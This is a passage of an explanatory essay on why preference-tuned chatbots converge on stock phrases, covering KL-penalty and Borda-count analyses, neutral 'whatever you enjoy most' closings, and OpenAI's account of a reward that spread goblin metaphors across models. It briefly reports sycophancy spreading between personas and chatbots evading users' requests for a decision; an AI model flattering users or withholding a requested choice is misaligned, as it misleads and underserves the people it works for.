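Slocum and colleagues also blame the KL penalty, but for a different reason. It combines two terms with the same weight, β. One rewards the chatbot for high entropy, which means spreading its probability over many answers, and the other rewards it for giving answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. When developers lower β to let the chatbot improve on the reference model, they also weaken the reward for variety.

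*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty in the same way but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. At the optimum, every answer the reference model could give does keep some probability, but this offers little protection. With a 55 to 45 preference, equal starting shares and β = 0.01, the less popular closing would appear about once in 500 million answers.

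GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the problem is the training target itself. The reward, the reference model and β together determine the best probabilities, which have a single peak at common settings. A better training algorithm would only bring the chatbot closer to that narrow target. In their 2026 summary of the work, they give two reasons for the peak. First, a modest difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability, so at a β of 0.001 there is effectively one answer. Second, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so lowering β doesn't improve the odds of the rarer one.

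Researchers also disagree about which direction of the KL divergence to use. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the chatbot's own answers, so the chatbot can ignore an acceptable answer with little penalty. Forward KL averages over the comparison model's answers and heavily penalises leaving one out. Lambert explains the common intuition that reverse KL settles on one peak while forward KL covers several. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) applies this intuition to training with verifiable rewards, and argues that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a way to prevent the loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition doesn't reliably hold when the divergence is used as a penalty, because changing the penalty also changes the target, and the new target can be just as narrow. Xiao and colleagues likewise show that replacing KL with others from a broad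 family of divergences doesn't remove the bias they describe.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the pursuit of average reward. During training, a chatbot gives its common answers more often and so gets more feedback on them. If a common answer earns more than the current average, its probability grows faster than that of an equally good but rarer answer. Sinha and colleagues describe this with an equation for the speed at which the log of the odds changes:

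> speed of change = (probability of A × advantage of A) − (probability of B × advantage of B)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. With only two closings, the speed equals twice the product of their probabilities times the reward gap. The better closing therefore gains fastest when the two are equally common and slows as it takes over, but without a penalty it never stops gaining.

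Sinha and colleagues also trained a program to move through a grid with two end points that earned the same reward. There were 35 routes to one and 7 to the other. Using a standard training algorithm, the program found both, but by the end of training almost every run reached the one with more routes, despite an added incentive for variety. If language behaves similarly, an idea with many possible phrasings could crowd out an equally good idea with few, though a grid is much simpler than a chatbot.

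They describe this collapse as inevitable whatever the regularisation, which is too strong for ordinary RLHF. Their theorem covers only average reward. With a KL penalty, the favoured closing in the two-closing example stops gaining at 88% when β is 0.1, and they say that the penalty opposes the collapse. They also claim that collapse doesn't depend on unequal rewards, which can be true when two equally good answers compete with worse ones. But if every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and their equation predicts no change.

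Zhang, Yu and colleagues point to an additional cause in the data, which they say makes the effects of the algorithm worse. They argue that even with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser, training would reproduce the raters' taste for familiar text and then amplify it.

These explanations are more compatible than they sound. The raters' choices determine the reward gap, the reference model determines the starting odds, and β determines how much the gap grows. Removing the KL penalty would make the chatbot narrower, so Xiao and Slocum and their colleagues object to the penalty's form rather than its existence, and their remedies change that form. The explanations differ on what happens to two equally useful closings when one starts out more common. GX-Chen and colleagues expect the closings to keep their original odds if their rewards are equal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues expect the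 more familiar one to gain, because raters will reward it slightly more. Sinha and colleagues expect the more common one to gain from training itself, as long as other answers are worse.

Amplifying the majority's choice can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that if raters disagree because some made mistakes, giving the majority extra weight removes errors, as a vote does. If 55% of raters recognise the correct boiling point of water, a chatbot should give that answer every time. But the same formula also applies to questions of taste, where the other 45% have not made a mistake.

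### How closely real training follows the formula

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested much of this chain on questions about everyday decisions. Each question offered two reasonable actions reflecting opposing values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions covered six pairs of values. For each pair, the researchers trained reward models to favour one side, using data in which that side won on 100%, 75% or 55% of the training questions. They then trained Llama 3.1 on the resulting rewards. They calculated the objective exactly for the two actions instead of sampling answers, which removed one source of noise. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the values below are converted.

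With a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), the trained models favoured the intended side on 92% of new questions when the data were unanimous, on 93% when the split was 75 to 25, and on 70% when it was 55 to 45. With a much stronger penalty (β = 0.2), the figures were 52%, 58% and 47%. Under the weak penalty, the 55 to 45 split produced a clear lean, but not the near-certainty that the formula predicts.

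The reward models explain much of the difference. Under Bradley–Terry, a 75 to 25 split should produce a reward gap of about 1.10, and a 55 to 45 split a gap of 0.20. The reward models, each trained on only about 220 to 250 pairs, typically learned gaps of 0.03 to 0.26 for the first and no more than 0.01 for the second. Even a gap of 0.01 is large when β is 0.001, because it multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The bigger problem was that the 55 to 45 reward models, on average, gave the higher score to the side that won more often in the data on only about two-thirds of the questions. That is close to the 70% for the trained chatbots, as one would expect if training amplified small gaps whether or not they favored the right side.

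The 75 to 25 data show a kind of amplification that the formula leaves out. A quarter of the labels favoured the minority's side, yet the reward models scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, so the minority had lost most of its influence before reinforcement learning began. Dierking and colleagues created the disagreement by reversing the labels on randomly chosen questions, so nothing in a question marked it as an exception. Ordinary preference data may have a similar problem when only one person judges each comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT. If 45 people in 100 would have chosen differently, the reward model can only infer that from other comparisons.

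The starting model also mattered. At β = 0.1, for four of the six pairs of values, the trained model favoured the side the base model had already preferred, whichever side it was trained towards. This roughly fits the role of the reference probabilities in the formula. The percentages are less certain, because Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration only once. After RLHF, the models also gave the two answer letters less than half of their total probability on average, so the multiple-choice results describe only part of what the models might have written.

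Training may also stop before it reaches the best probabilities. According to the identity in the derivation, a chatbot falls short of the highest possible objective by β times its KL divergence from the best probabilities. When β is small, even a large divergence lowers the objective only slightly. In the tea example with β = 0.05, the optimum is 98%, but moving from 50% to 88% achieves about nine-tenths of the possible improvement. Going on to 98% would add little, so a developer watching the score might reasonably stop at 88%. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early can reduce the bias, but argue that it can't remove it, because training is still moving towards a skewed target.

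DPO has the same optimum in theory. It uses the formula for the best probabilities to express the reward gap in terms of the chatbot's own odds.

> reward gap = β × log(chatbot's odds of A against B / reference odds of A against B)

If 55% of raters prefer the first closing, the left side is 0.20. Dividing by β gives the same change in odds as RLHF, and so the same 88% at β = 0.1. This holds only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the comparisons cover the answers that matter, and the chatbot can represent the best probabilities and trains long enough to reach them. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which DPO did worse than methods with a reward model. One proposed reason is that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which may differ from what the chatbot writes as its behaviour changes.

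The number of judgments per pair matters even more for DPO. If the data contain only one vote on a pair, the winner has 100% of the votes, and the log of 100/0 is infinite. An exact fit would therefore make the chatbot never give the losing answer, whatever the value of β. In practice, training stops before that point, and other comparisons may counteract the effect. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on unanimous preferences, it favoured the trained side almost completely at every penalty they tried, from β = 0.05 to β = 2.

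## Why answers about taste end with "whatever you enjoy most"

The amplification formula applies to any phrase that raters slightly prefer, but it doesn't explain why they would prefer "the best tea is whichever one you enjoy most" to a recommendation. One possible reason is that raters with different tastes can all accept the noncommittal answer as their second choice. The sentence could also come from magazine articles, from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, or from the rules that developers write for their chatbots.

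No published study appears to have counted how often chatbots end answers this way. Counting would be harder than it was for "delve", because the closing has many wordings, such as "it comes down to personal preference". Existing tools measure other patterns. For example, the Slop Score from EQ-Bench, which Wu and colleagues describe, is a weighted measure of overused words, contrast constructions and three-word sequences in essays and creative writing. It is therefore unclear how common the habit is, and much of the reasoning below is inference.

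### A second choice for everyone

Suppose a user asks which hot drink to have in the morning, and a third of raters favour tea, a third coffee and a third cocoa. The chatbot can recommend one drink, or give a neutral answer that describes all three and ends with "whichever one you enjoy most". Each rater ranks the answer recommending their favourite drink first, the neutral answer second and the other two recommendations joint last.

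When raters compare the neutral answer with the tea recommendation, the tea group votes for tea and the other two groups vote for the neutral answer, which wins two to one. It beats coffee and cocoa by the same margin. Any two drinks tie, because the third group has no preference between them. Although the neutral answer is nobody's first choice, it earns the highest reward, log 2 (about 0.69) above each recommendation.

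At β = 0.1, training multiplies the neutral answer's odds against each recommendation by 2 to the power 10, or 1,024. If the reference model gives all four answers equally often, the best chatbot under the formula gives the neutral one 99.7% of the time. Even if the reference model gave the neutral answer only 1% of the time and divided the rest equally among the drinks, the best chatbot would give it 91% of the time.

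This depends on raters tolerating an answer that avoids the question. Suppose some raters in each group dislike evasion so much that they rank the neutral answer below all three drinks. The table shows the results at β = 0.1 with equal starting probabilities.

| Raters in each group who rank the neutral answer last | Raters who prefer it to a given recommendation | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|
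| 0% | 66.7% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% |
| 20% | 53.3% | 56% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 46.7% | 8% |

At 25% the neutral answer has no advantage, and beyond that, training makes it rarer than any of the recommendations. A fairly small change in how raters feel about evasion could therefore determine whether a chatbot gives the neutral answer nearly always or hardly ever.

The number of options also matters. With two equally popular drinks, the neutral answer only ties with each recommendation. With ten, it beats each of them by nine to one, and it stays ahead until about 44% of the raters in each group rank it last. If the example is roughly right, the closing should be more common in answers about the best novel, where tastes vary widely, than in answers about tea versus coffee. That would be easy to test, but nobody seems to have done so.

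### Hidden context

The reward model's input contains the question and the answer, but not which drink the rater likes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context: it affects raters' choices, but the reward model doesn't receive it. A rater's identity is also hidden context. If a developer combines data from raters who had different instructions, those instructions are too.

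With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that here means ranking each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. In the example with three equal groups, the neutral answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons on average, and each recommendation wins about 44%.

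Borda count can even overrule a majority. Suppose 55% of raters favour tea, and coffee and cocoa have 22.5% each. The tea recommendation beats the neutral answer by 55 to 45 and each of the other drinks by about 66 to 34. But the neutral answer beats coffee and cocoa by 77.5 to 22.5, so its average chance of winning is 66.7%, compared with 62.5% for tea. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these percentages gives the neutral answer a reward about 0.14 higher than tea's. At β = 0.1 and with equal starting probabilities, the best chatbot would give the neutral answer about 80% of the time, although most raters would prefer the tea recommendation. With real data, the outcome would also depend on which pairs the developer collected. If raters compared only the tea recommendation and the neutral answer, tea would win.

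Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. Each comparison counts equally, however much depends on it, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

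The same can happen with drinks. Suppose a rater would value a recommendation of their own drink at 10, the neutral answer at 2 and a recommendation of another drink at 0. A recommendation then has an average value of about 3.3 across the three groups, compared with 2 for the neutral answer. The rankings are the same as before, so the neutral answer still wins two to one. If raters valued the neutral answer at 4, it would be the best answer on average, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of answers from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

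The problem goes away if the disagreement is random and equally large for every answer, because the reward model then normally ranks answers by their average value. Questions of taste are unlikely to meet this condition, since people disagree sharply about whether to recommend cocoa and much less about a sentence that offends no one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether the effects of hidden context could be detected in real preference data, using a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number, then measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. The share was 89% when they trained on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and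 53% on the two combined. Mixing the instructions had added disagreement that the answers couldn't account for. The same method might show how much raters disagree about tea recommendations, but the experiment didn't cover questions of taste.

One use the researchers propose for the method would probably make neutral closings more common. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores, the figure fell to 13%, because answers that were helpful but harmful had drawn conflicting judgments in the data. Raters also disagree about drink recommendations, so judging those by the bottom of their range would favour an answer that everyone ranks second.

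### How far the example fits real raters

The theorem about Borda count holds, but applying it to this closing depends on the invented rankings. Researchers have not asked raters with known tastes to compare a neutral answer with recommendations. Real answers also mix the two. A chatbot can recommend Assam, suggest Darjeeling for people who find Assam heavy, and still end with "whatever you enjoy most."

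Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, so they may not vote for their own favourite drink. A careful rater who loves coffee might choose the neutral answer because the user could prefer tea, which would produce the same data for a different reason. The InstructGPT labelers had instructions to reward epistemic humility, which could also have led them to choose neutral answers.

In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, people liked vague answers much less than reward models did, so people may dislike evasion more than a chatbot's habits suggest. But the judges were experts, and the table above shows how much depends on the exact share of people who dislike evasion.

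A reader commenting on an early essay about ChatGPT in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective blamed the chatbot's "averageness" on training it to satisfy the tastes of a huge number of people. That is close to the pooled-raters explanation, but "average" is slightly misleading. The neutral answer wins because it is an acceptable compromise, even though every rater would prefer a recommendation suited to their own taste.

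### Magazine articles and example answers

Long before chatbots, writers of magazine guides to wine or running shoes ended by telling readers to choose what they like. A base model trained on many such guides will give that sentence some probability when it writes about tea, and preference tuning could then raise that probability. Nobody has measured how often the sentence occurs in training text or in base models' output, so its probability before tuning is unknown.

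There is better evidence for supervised fine-tuning as a cause. text-davinci-002, the model discussed in the 2022 post on mode collapse, repeatedly answered that matters were up to the individual, even though it had not been trained with RLHF.

The pooled-raters example doesn't explain that case well, unless the habit came from the RLHF models that may have written some of the training answers. OpenAI kept model-written answers only if they got top marks, which should favour answers that somebody loved, while the neutral answer in the example is everyone's second choice. Labelers may still have given cautious answers top marks because their instructions favoured humility, or the closing may have come from the examples that people wrote.

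The blogger Goedecke considers a similar mix of causes for ChatGPT's punchy one-liners in *The OpenAI house style is exhausting*. Raters may like them, OpenAI's staff may have a poor ear for prose, the company may have been trying to do well on Chatbot Arena, or the habit may come from a quirk of the training data. He doesn't choose between these explanations, but he notices that GPT-4o had the habit more than OpenAI's o1 and o3. This hints that post-training matters, since models from one company probably learn from much of the same web text. But it is one reader's impression, and it concerns one-liners rather than answers about taste.

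Two experiments would help to separate these causes. A researcher could ask a model the same few hundred questions of taste after each stage of its training and count how many answers end with some version of "whatever you enjoy most." Raters could also compare answers that differ only in their last sentence. If the closing were already common after supervised fine-tuning and raters were indifferent to it, the pooled-raters explanation would be doubtful.

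### Developers' rules on opinions

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) write in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the company continually updates its systems to follow these guidelines more closely, so the rules could influence how a chatbot answers questions of taste. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours in the first version, published in 2024. Answers from InstructGPT and text-davinci-002 had told users to decide for themselves two years earlier, so the habit can't have begun with the Model Spec, though the document may have helped to preserve it.

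In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to treat matters of personal preference as casual conversation "while respecting individual tastes". Its example is a user who says they like anchovy ice cream and asks what the chatbot thinks. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should generally give relevant context without taking a stance. In the same part of the document, OpenAI describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy" and tells the model not to steer users towards an agenda of its own.

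None of this forbids a chatbot from recommending a tea to someone who asks for one. It can respect the tastes a user has stated and still suggest something new, and suggesting Assam doesn't push an agenda. But a rater or model that applied the rule broadly could easily prefer the neutral answer.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is no longer sure they like their boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you", then asks the user to think back to when things started to change. OpenAI rejects a reply that says yes because it answers the question for the user.

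In the second example, a user asks whether to buy shares in Acme. OpenAI rejects an evasive reply that says the chatbot isn't a licensed adviser and that the choice involves the user's goals, timeline and risk tolerance. The approved reply also declines to give direct financial advice, but it adds that broad index funds suit most people's goals better than individual stocks, and it offers to set out the case for and against Acme. In both examples, the chatbot may defer to the user if it also tells them something useful. By that standard, "whichever one you enjoy most" would be acceptable only after a useful comparison of teas.

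OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers, false premises, guidance for older models, and being clear about capabilities and limits, plus some small edits. None of the listed changes is about taste.

Other guidance from OpenAI discourages hedging. In a report on an expanded Model Spec released before GPT-4.5, The Decoder quoted the company as wanting its models to act like "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. On 3 March 2026, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" and reflected user feedback. People complain about excessive confidence too, as the last item shows.

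Anthropic also trains its models on written principles, which it calls a constitution. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow such documents, the company uses it to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. An open-minded chatbot might leave the choice of tea to the user or suggest one the user hasn't considered, so open-mindedness alone wouldn't necessarily lead it to end with "whatever you enjoy most".

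### Offers and teasers

Many answers end with an offer of more work, such as "Would you like me to compare green and black tea?" Unlike the neutral closing, an offer gives the user something if they accept it. A teaser hints at information the answer could have included, as in the invented line "There's one mistake that ruins most cups of tea. Want to know what it is?"

OpenAI acknowledged this habit on 16 March 2026, when it announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", including "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The announcement gives no cause and no figures for how common the phrasing was before or after the update.

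OpenAI's written rules may have contributed. Several of the approved replies in its October 2025 Model Spec end by asking what the user wants. One about Acme offers to look up analyst reports and asks "How would you like to proceed?", and a reply to a lonely user ends by asking what would help most. If developers write training examples in the same style, a model could learn to end most answers this way, including those that need no follow-up. OpenAI hasn't said that this happened.

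Pooled raters could favour offers for much the same reason as neutral answers. Suppose one group of raters wants brewing instructions after a recommendation of Assam, another wants prices and a third wants to know about caffeine. Including only one of these would please a single group, and including all three would make the answer long. One sentence offering all three gives each group part of what it wanted. Raters who judge one answer at a time also have no reason to be tired of the offer, which a regular user may have read hundreds of times. This too is inference, since no study appears to have compared answers that differ only in whether they end with an offer.

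### When the neutral closing helps

A chatbot asked only "Which tea should I drink in the morning?" doesn't know whether the user takes milk, avoids caffeine or hates bitter drinks. The best choice may depend on these facts, which only the user knows. If users' tastes are split equally among three teas, recommending any one of them will suit one user in three.

The case for deferring to the user is stronger in the break-up example, because the user knows far more about the relationship than the chatbot does and will have to live with the result, whereas a poor choice of tea means one disappointing cup. A recommendation with a reason can also be useful even when it is wrong. A user who dislikes strong tea and reads "Assam, because it's strong" knows to look for something milder, but the neutral closing gives them nothing to disagree with.

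Ending with "whatever you enjoy most" fails most clearly when the user has asked for a decision. Someone who writes "just pick one for me" already knows that they should drink what they enjoy, and wants the chatbot to choose. Someone who has never tried any of the teas can't know which one they enjoy most, and someone buying tea for a colleague needs to know what most people like. In each case the chatbot could name a tea and say what would change its advice, which takes no more space than the closing. For an undecided user, it could ask one question about milk or caffeine before choosing.

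Dierking and colleagues argue that a narrow default is useful when a chatbot lacks context, as long as the user can override it. In their example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. By the same reasoning, a neutral closing could be a reasonable default if the chatbot dropped it as soon as a user asked for a firm choice.

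Training may make it harder for a chatbot to choose when asked. When Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement about values, the models became steadily worse at answering from the other side, even when explicitly instructed to. Most failures came on questions where the models could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. The researchers didn't train any model to be neutral, so it is unknown whether a chatbot with a strong habit of leaving the choice to the user also gets worse at making one.

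## How a rewarded phrase spreads to other answers and later models

OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful personality. This comes close to following a verbal tic from a rater's choice to a finished chatbot, which no one has done for "whatever you enjoy most".

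### How OpenAI found the cause

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare. The increases didn't look alarming at the time. No test score had dropped, and a single use of "goblin" in an answer could be charming.

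GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later, this time concentrated in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which worked through a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. The Nerdy prompt described a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI argues that the mentions should have been spread more evenly if the model had only been repeating an internet trend.

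The prompt itself could explain some of the goblins. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to check whether training had added to them. Codex compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

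That figure counts datasets rather than answers, and OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in topic, but answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the higher scores may have come from that playfulness rather than the word. Swapping "goblin" for an equally playful word in otherwise identical answers would separate the two, but OpenAI reports no such test. Either way, the answers with goblins scored higher, so training made them more probable.

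Even a small part of a reward can pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judge models passed their preferences for particular animals to the models they scored, although the scored text was numbers or syllables. In two of the settings, a component that made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance carried the preference.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

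OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other answers. When it tracked the words during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. In an invented example, the share of answers with a goblin might rise from 1% to 4% under Nerdy and from 0.01% to 0.04% elsewhere. Both rates would quadruple, though goblins would remain a hundred times as common under Nerdy. Rewarding one kind of answer can change the other because the same model weights produce both.

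A parallel rise is good evidence of transfer, though OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the spread under controlled conditions, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had a language model answer a wide range of questions, always including the word "Goblin", then trained the small models to imitate the answers through supervised fine-tuning. Each training run put one of 15 system prompts before every example. They then tested each model under its training prompt and under others.

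The habit's spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. After training with a prompt that described a playful mentor, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit appeared mostly under the training prompt.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays unless told otherwise. They suggest that training under a prompt close to this default changes something all the model's personas share. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. The smaller the shift, the more the habit tended to spread. Averaged over goblins and three other trained behaviours, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and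 0.59 for Llama.

The playful-mentor result appears to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which the Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, partly because the two teams measured different things. In the invented example above, the habit quadruples everywhere, but Zhao and colleagues would still count it as staying with its prompt because the gap between the two rates grows to almost four percentage points. They also used imitation, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning on much larger models.

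A model's earlier training also affects how far a new habit spreads. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then repeated the training under other prompts, the gap averaged only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. This is unsurprising, since the first stage had already put goblins into ordinary answers. More tellingly, goblin training also made sycophancy, which they taught in the second stage, spread further, reducing its gap from 20.7 points to 7.4. A chatbot that has been through many rounds of training may therefore be worse than a fresh model at keeping a new habit within one personality.

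### From one model to the next

Developers often train a model on an earlier model's text, which gives a verbal tic a second way to spread. OpenAI describes a loop that begins when training rewards a playful style. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a particular word, and the model starts to use that word in more of its samples. Developers then add some of those samples to the supervised fine-tuning data, and a model trained on them uses the word even more readily.

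A rewarded phrase can become more common with each model trained on the previous model's answers, because its final share depends on its share in the reference model. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a tic and the reward triples its odds, raising the share to 2.9%. If the next model learns from those answers and starts at 2.9%, the same reward raises the share to 8.3%. The third model reaches 21% and the fourth 45%. If the answers weren't reused, every model would start at 1% and end at 2.9%. Dropping the reward after the third model wouldn't undo the increase, since the fourth would still learn from answers of which 21% contain the tic. These invented figures assume that nobody filters the answers and that each new model copies the share exactly.

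GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI never offered that personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

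The evidence for the loop is weaker than for the reward. OpenAI found the words in the fine-tuning data but doesn't report how many of those examples came from Nerdy training or how GPT-5.5 would have behaved without them. The faulty reward may also still have been in use when GPT-5.5's training began, so reused data and further training with the same reward could both have contributed.

### What OpenAI did about it

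OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For future training, it removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, where employees had noticed the goblins during testing. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of animals and creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

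The post gives no figures for a model trained after the clean-up, so it can't show how well the filtering worked. Zhao and colleagues tested another way to stop a habit from spreading. While training a Llama model to mention goblins under the "helpful assistant" prompt, they penalised it for departing from its original answers when it had no system prompt. The model then mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under the training prompt, but in 6.1% under other prompts, down from 50.5%. A developer might use such a penalty to keep a playful personality under one prompt without it spreading to others, although nobody has shown that this works for the reward and models OpenAI used.

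### A designed reward and a rater's taste

Unlike the overall rankings used for InstructGPT, the Nerdy reward was meant only to make the model sound like a particular character. OpenAI doesn't report whether people or another model gave the scores. Even a person who disliked goblins could have scored them highly for suiting the character, so the goblins aren't evidence that ordinary raters like them.

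The later steps could work the same way for a phrase that raters do like, because the amplification formula depends on the size of the reward gap, not its cause. Reused answers may also bring a tic into ordinary comparisons, since OpenAI lists preference data among the places where rewarded outputs can end up. If the better of two answers happens to mention a goblin, the comparison will also count in favour of mentioning goblins, as may have happened with jargon in the Skywork data.

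### Elias and the lighthouse

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) ran five short prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each on four models. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a small version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Outsiders can rarely audit a company's rewards, but they can search an open model's training data. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% mentioned a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character named Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words taken from the most common names, places and jobs.

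Hamilton and Mimno then looked for a source by comparing the stories with 2,700 recent English novels and with OLMo 3's public training data, which they sorted into fiction and non-fiction with an automatic classifier. The table gives occurrences per million words for five of the 11.

| Word | Model stories | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's web data | Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data |
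|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The three names are much more common in the post-training fiction than in novels or on the web, but far rarer than in what the models write. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053, or just under 4%, contained at least one core word. The list of core words also includes "baker", "mayor" and "librarian", so a story could be counted without mentioning Elias or a lighthouse.

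Core words became more common in the training data with each stage, appearing in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for DPO and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair, so the increase doesn't establish whether preference tuning taught the model to write about lighthouses more often. If the rejected stories had just as many lighthouses, DPO would not have trained the model to add more. The data is public, so the rejected stories would be easy to count too.

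The researchers leave explaining the pattern to future work, but they suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and towards the safest material left. A simpler explanation is also possible. Many of the training stories are fan fiction, with characters and settings that a bare "Write a story" wouldn't call for. The lighthouse stories are concentrated among the generic ones, so a few examples may have strongly influenced how the model answers a generic request.

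*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls Hamilton and Mimno's work an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents, a stronger claim than any in the original paper. Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared, which would be necessary to establish the cause.

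The search also doesn't cover the other three models. Gemini used "Elias" more than 10,000 times per million words, while Claude used it only about 9 times, and OLMo's most common name was Elara. All four models wrote about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno think current models probably share some preference data, but OLMo's files don't show what Google or Anthropic used.

### "I will catch you steadily"

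Chinese users of ChatGPT complain about its stock phrase 我会稳稳地接住你, which literally means "I will catch you steadily". Wilkins describes the complaint in *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, a Futurism article that summarises a report by Zeyi Yang in WIRED. ChatGPT uses the phrase to offer to talk about someone's feelings, and it became so familiar that users drew ChatGPT as a giant airbag waiting to break a person's fall. ChatGPT also repeats an advertising line from the shopping platform Pinduoduo that asks people to help "slash the price".

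According to Wilkins, WIRED suggests that the cause is mode collapse, brought on by annotators who favour familiar phrases. This fits the advertising line better than the promise to catch people. Native speakers find that promise unnaturally tender, like a therapist's slogan in an answer about mathematics, according to *Το ChatGPT στην Κίνα υπόσχεται να «σε κρατήσει με ασφάλεια»*, an article on the Greek news site LiFO. LiFO offers two other explanations. The model may be carrying over the casual English "I've got you", which sounds much heavier in Chinese, or training may have rewarded it for sounding supportive. All three explanations are guesses, because neither article reports how often the phrase occurs or compares a model before and after preference tuning.

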